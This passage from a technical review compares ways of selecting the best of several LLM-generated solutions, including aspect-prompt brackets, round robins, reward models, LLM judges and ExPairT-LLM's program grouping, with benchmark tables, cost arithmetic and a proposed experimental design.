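Guan and Du's bracket with five aspect prompts needs no training. They tested it on the AIME, HMMT, HLE and legal-move chess problems described earlier, and on a second chess task with 300 positions from grandmaster games. The task is to find White's best move, and the chess program Stockfish scores the result in pawns.

In every setting, the generator wrote eight solutions. GPT-5-mini judged the solutions by GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-8B, and Gemini-2.5-Flash judged those by Gemini-3.1-Pro. The aspect bracket had three main competitors:

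- a majority vote on the final answer;
- a reward model with 8 billion parameters, Skywork-Reward-V2;
- aspect approvals, in which the same judge sees each solution alone, answers yes or no to each aspect prompt, and the solution with the most approvals wins.

The table also includes their bracket with the general question, asked five times per match. The table gives accuracy in percent, except in the rows for the best chess move.

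| Generator and task | Majority vote | Reward model | Aspect approvals | Bracket, general question | Bracket, aspect prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro, AIME | 96.7 | 97.3 | 96.7 | 95.3 | 98.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro, HMMT | 50.5 | 50.5 | 50.5 | 49.5 | 54.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro, HLE | 48.0 | 43.3 | 46.3 | 43.3 | 49.7 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro, legal move | 99.0 | 98.0 | 97.3 | 96.7 | 98.7 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro, best move (pawns) | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
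| GPT-5.2, AIME | 66.0 | 68.0 | 78.0 | 69.3 | 82.7 |
| GPT-5.2, HMMT | 26.9 | 30.1 | 36.6 | 31.2 | 39.8 |
| GPT-5.2, HLE | 12.0 | 11.7 | 12.7 | 11.0 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.2, legal move | 52.7 | 58.3 | 62.0 | 61.7 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.2, best move (pawns) | 1.87 | 1.67 | 1.86 | 1.52 | 1.98 |

The aspect bracket did better than its three main competitors in 14 of 15 settings, including all five with Qwen3-8B. The exception was legal moves by Gemini-3.1-Pro, where the majority vote got one more problem right.

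Some of the leads are small. Guan and Du resampled the problems to estimate the uncertainty in the lead over aspect approvals for two generators, Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.2. The lead was clearly above zero in seven of the ten settings, but not on HMMT with either generator, where a lead of 3 to 4 points is only three or four problems. They did not report such estimates for the lead over the reward model.

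The comparison with the reward model also gives the bracket an advantage, because the reward model has 8 billion parameters and writes no reasoning, while the bracket uses much more capable judges. Comparing the bracket with aspect approvals is fairer because both use the same judge and the same aspects.

Using a bracket is not enough for good selection. The bracket that used the general question did worse than aspect approvals in nine of ten settings, and it did worse than the reward model in six and tied with it in one. With a single verdict per match, it averaged 1.31 pawns on GPT-5.2's best-move problems, slightly below the 1.38 for a single answer without selection.

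In a rough comparison based on the table, aspect prompts improve accuracy more than the pairwise format does in all eight settings that measure accuracy. For legal moves by GPT-5.2, replacing approvals with pairwise comparisons raises accuracy by 8.0 points, and replacing the general question with aspect prompts raises it by 8.3. On AIME with the same generator, the gains are 4.7 and 13.3 points. There is no result for a general question about one solution at a time, so we can't tell whether the two gains would be additive.

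Part of the gain from pairwise comparison may come from avoiding ties. Five yes-or-no prompts give each solution a score from 0 to 5, so at least two of eight solutions must tie. If several share the top score, the program picks among them at random, while a bracket makes the judge compare them. A pointwise score on a finer scale would be a stronger alternative to pairwise comparison than the number of yes answers.

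The method also worked when the same small model wrote and judged the solutions. GPT-5-mini reached 64.7% on AIME with the aspect bracket, compared with 57.3% for approvals and 53.3% for a majority vote. Gemini-2.5-Flash reached 73.0% on legal chess moves with the aspect bracket, compared with 62.0% for approvals and 62.7% for a majority vote.

### Brackets against round robins

Guan and Du compared several formats on the legal-move problems, using the same five aspect prompts and eight solutions by GPT-5.2. Double elimination removes a candidate after its second loss. A Swiss tournament keeps every candidate and pairs those with similar records in each round. The last column of the table shows how much of the possible improvement over a single answer each procedure achieved.

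| Procedure | Matches | Accuracy | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, no selection | 0 | 57.3% | 0% |
| Aspect approvals | 0 | 62.0% | 21% |
| Single elimination | 7 | 70.0% | 56% |
| Swiss, three rounds | 12 | 70.3% | 57% |
| Double elimination | 14 or 15 | 72.3% | 66% |
| Round robin, highest Copeland score | 28 | 75.7% | 81% |
| Perfect selection | – | 80.0% | 100% |

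In a Swiss tournament with eight candidates, four are undefeated after the first round, two after the second and one after the third. Undefeated candidates play each other, so their matches form an ordinary bracket, and the other five matches can't change the winner. The difference of one problem between the two formats must come from pairings or coin tosses.

The round robin led single elimination by 17 problems, which is more than half of the gap between single elimination and perfect selection. Guan and Du are therefore generous to single elimination when they conclude that it captures most of the information in the full set of comparisons.

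The 17-problem difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The round robin missed an available right answer on only 13 problems, so the bracket could have beaten it on at most 13, and it could have beaten the bracket on at most 30. Even a split as uneven as 30 to 13 would occur less than 2% of the time if the two procedures were equally good. But this comparison covers only one generator on one task, and the round robin used four times as many calls.

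The results for the other formats are less clear. On the best-move problems, double elimination did slightly better than single elimination with Gemini-3.1-Pro (0.19 pawns against 0.17) and slightly worse with GPT-5.2 (1.91 against 1.98). Gemini-3.1-Pro's single-elimination score ranged from 0.13 to 0.21 when only the bracket's seeding changed, so a difference of 0.02 or 0.03 is weak evidence about the format.

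*Reward Reasoning Model* provides a second direct comparison. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct generated eight solutions to each MATH problem, and a reasoning judge compared them in a knockout or round-robin tournament. The round-robin results were converted into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

| Procedure | Judge calls | Accuracy, 7-billion judge | Accuracy, 32-billion judge |
|---|---|---|---|
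| Bracket, one verdict per match | 7 | 88.2% | 90.0% |
| Round robin, one verdict per match | 28 | 88.5% | 90.3% |
| Bracket, eight verdicts per match | 56 | 88.7% | 90.4% |
| Round robin, eight verdicts per match | 224 | 88.8% | 90.5% |

The round robin led in every like-for-like comparison, but by no more than 0.3 points. A bracket with eight verdicts per match did slightly better than a round robin with one, but needed twice as many calls. A majority vote reached 86.8%, and a 72-billion-parameter pointwise model that scores each reasoning step reached 88.5%.

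The differences are small partly because better selection could add little. Perfect selection would have reached 91.7%, and the single-verdict bracket with the larger judge came within 1.7 points of that. On the legal-move problems, the bracket was 10 points short of perfect selection. A round robin can help more when the pool often contains a right answer that the bracket misses.

### Judges as rerankers

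A round robin can't make up for a weak judge. In *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested ten open judge models on mathematics, code and instruction following, with answers from up to eight generators. Each pool held nine random samples and one greedy answer, which the generator produces by choosing the most probable token at every step.

The judge either rated each answer from 1 to 5 or compared all 45 pairs. The main measure was

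(accuracy with the judge − accuracy of the greedy answer) / (accuracy with perfect selection − accuracy of the greedy answer)

A value of 1 means perfect selection, and 0 means no improvement over the greedy answer. If the greedy answer is right 60% of the time and perfect selection would reach 80%, a value of 0.18 means the selected answer is right 63.6% of the time.

| Selector | Average value |
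|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.177 |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.171 |
| Best reward model | 0.113 |
| Self-Taught Evaluator 70B | 0.095 |
| Seven smaller judges | −0.149 to 0.039 |
| Random choice | −0.193 |

These averages use whichever protocol worked better for each judge, rating or pairwise comparison, so they don't show which protocol produced each result. The two best judges beat the best reward model but achieved less than a fifth of the possible improvement. No judge reliably improved the generators' code.

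Four of the ten judges had negative values, so returning the greedy answer would have worked better than using any of those four. The greedy answer depends only on the base model's probabilities. It beat a random sample, so those probabilities carried useful information on these tasks, which selection by a weak judge discarded. This doesn't show that selecting the sample with the highest total log-probability would work as well, because greedy decoding generates an answer rather than choosing one from a pool.

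Testing a judge on the wrong pairs can also give a misleading picture of how well it selects. On RewardBench, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Critic was only about 4 points less accurate than the 70-billion version, but as a selector it scored 0.039 and the larger one scored 0.177. Zhou and colleagues suggest that RewardBench is easier because the two answers in each pair come from different generators, so a judge can often pick the right one by its style. Candidates in best-of-n come from one generator and look more alike.

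### Round robins over groups of programs

Comparisons can also be easier when the candidates are programs, because a computer can run them. *ExPairT-LLM* (Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen, 2026) uses a round robin to select one of 25 programs.

1. A computer runs every program on five test inputs and groups the programs that give the same outputs.
2. For each pair of groups, a judge reads the task and the two sets of outputs, and picks the more suitable set.
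3. The group with the highest Copeland score wins.
4. The judge looks for an input on which programs within the winning group would behave differently. If it suggests one, the computer runs the programs to check.
5. If the outputs do differ, the method splits the group and returns to step 2. Otherwise it returns a program from the group.

The judge chooses between outputs for a specific input, so it never has to decide which of two long programs is better. If the task is to return the length of a word, the judge might decide whether the output for "Banana" should be 5 or 6. A program that always returns 6 would pass that test, but step 4 can expose it with the input "Apple".

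With OpenAI's o1-mini as judge, the method was right on 89% to 94% of HumanEval tasks, depending on which of five models wrote the programs. The strongest earlier method, B4, which compares programs by the generated tests they pass, was right on 64% to 81%. On the harder APPS tasks, the method was right on 81.4% and B4 on 54.3%. All these percentages exclude tasks where the programs were all right or all wrong.

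When Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen replaced the round robin with a rule that picks the largest group, accuracy on HumanEval fell by 24.6 points on average. Group size reflects how often the generator produces programs with the group's behaviour, so in this experiment a capable judge was a much better guide than frequency under the base model. Removing steps 4 and 5 lowered accuracy by 7.7 points.

They did not test a bracket, and their baselines did not use o1-mini, which is much stronger than most of the generators. The results therefore support using a strong judge on program outputs, but not a preference for round robins. Their theoretical guarantee assumes that errors are independent because the model has no memory between calls, but a model without memory can still make the repeated errors described earlier.

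### Calls, tokens and waiting time

The number of matches understates the cost of pairwise selection. A judge that scores one solution reads the problem and that solution, while a judge that compares two reads the problem and both, usually once in each order. With n candidates, k prompts, a problem of P tokens and solutions of L tokens, aspect approvals read

nk(P + L)

tokens in total, and an aspect bracket reads

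2(n − 1)k(P + 2L)

When solutions are much longer than the problem and n is large, the bracket processes about four times as much text, the figure Guan and Du give. At n = 8, the ratio is at most 3.5.

The table applies the same arithmetic to eight 1,000-token solutions and a 100-token problem. It leaves out the prompt instructions and the text the judge writes. A round is a set of calls that can run at the same time.

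| Procedure | Calls | Tokens read | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 8 | 8,800 | 1 |
| Five aspect approvals | 40 | 44,000 | 1 |
| Aspect bracket | 70 | 147,000 | 3 |
| Aspect Swiss tournament | 120 | 252,000 | 3 |
| Aspect double elimination | 140 or 150 | 294,000 or 315,000 | 6 or 7 |
| Aspect round robin | 280 | 588,000 | 1 |

Adding log-probability to the reward model's score would barely change the first row. The pairwise judges write out their reasoning, which takes more compute and makes each round slow. A developer with plenty of hardware and a user waiting may therefore prefer a round robin to a bracket, even though it uses more compute in total. Liu and colleagues name slow selection as the main limitation of their knockout.

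Grouping equivalent answers can sharply reduce the number of comparisons. A full round robin of 25 programs takes 300 comparisons. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen needed on average only 16.1 comparisons of outputs, about as many as a round robin of six groups, plus 9.6 searches for an input that distinguishes two programs.

### Finding the Copeland winner with fewer matches

A program can also find the round robin's winner without playing every match. It can guess a limit t on how many matches the winner loses and raise t when the guess is too low. This achieves the rate that Beretta and colleagues proved to be the best possible.

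1. Set t = 1.
2. Play matches between remaining candidates that have not met, and drop a candidate when it reaches t losses. Stop when at most 2t − 1 candidates remain.
3. Play all the missing matches of the candidates that remain, including those against dropped candidates.
4. If any of them finishes with fewer than t losses, return the one with the fewest. Otherwise double t and go back to step 2, keeping all earlier results.

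Step 2 can't get stuck, because if 2t candidates remained and had all played each other, they would average t − ½ losses from those matches alone, so at least one would already have t losses and have been dropped. The answer in step 4 is correct because every dropped candidate has at least t losses and the returned one has fewer.

With t = 1, this is the earlier method of checking the bracket winner against every candidate it has not met, which takes at most 11 matches for eight candidates. If the bracket winner loses an extra match, the program repeats the process with t = 2, and in the worst case it plays all 28 matches.

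The average number of matches depends on how often a pool has a Condorcet winner. Suppose that 90% of pools have one and take 11 matches, including the bracket and its extra matches, while the rest take the full 28. The average is then 12.7 matches, or 127 calls with five prompts in both orders. On the legal-move problems, the search would find a candidate with the highest Copeland score in less than half the calls of the round robin, as long as the program stored every verdict and enough pools had a Condorcet winner. However, it would need at least one more round than the bracket, and several more in pools without a Condorcet winner.

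### A direct test of both signals

None of the studies described here compares a calibrated sum of log-probability and reward with a bracket or round robin that uses the same two signals. Wang and colleagues calibrated weighted sums but did not run tournaments. Guan and Du tested tournaments, as did *Reward Reasoning Model*, but neither used the base model's log-probability. Yao and colleagues combined pointwise scores with pairwise comparisons in Joint Consistency, but took the scores from a judge.

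The pairwise procedure needs a judge that reads both solutions, because deciding matches by the weighted sum would simply select the solution with the highest sum. For a fair comparison, the judge and the pointwise reward model should be trained from the same starting model on the same data, and either both or neither should reason in writing. Liu and colleagues' comparison of the pairwise judge with the critic is a good model for this part of the design.

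The test would need the following scores, with the pairwise ones run in both a bracket and a round robin.

| Evaluation | Without log-probability | With log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| One solution at a time | r | r + w log p |
| Two solutions together | Judge's log-odds for i over j | Judge's log-odds + w(log pᵢ − log pⱼ) |

Comparing the columns would show whether likelihood helps, and comparing the rows would show whether reading both solutions helps. Likelihood might improve a pointwise score but add nothing to a pairwise judge, for instance because the judge already detects the strange answers that would be penalised for their low log-probability.

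All the procedures should choose from the same stored pools, using log-probabilities from the same model at the same temperature. The developer should fit w separately for each procedure, on the same calibration problems and at the pool size used in the test. A version with answer length in place of log p would show whether any benefit comes from likelihood or from a preference for short or long answers. The developer should measure final quality with known answers or human ratings, because another reward model might share the first one's errors.

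The procedures being compared should also use similar numbers of evaluator calls. A bracket of eight takes 14 calls when the judge sees each pair in both orders. The pointwise evaluator could score each candidate twice and average the scores, which takes 16 calls. To match the round robin's 56 calls, it could score each candidate seven times.

Such a test would need more problems than most of these studies used. Suppose two procedures differ by 2 points in accuracy, and only one of them is right on 10% of problems. An experiment then needs about 2,000 problems to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The largest sets that Guan and Du used have 300 problems.
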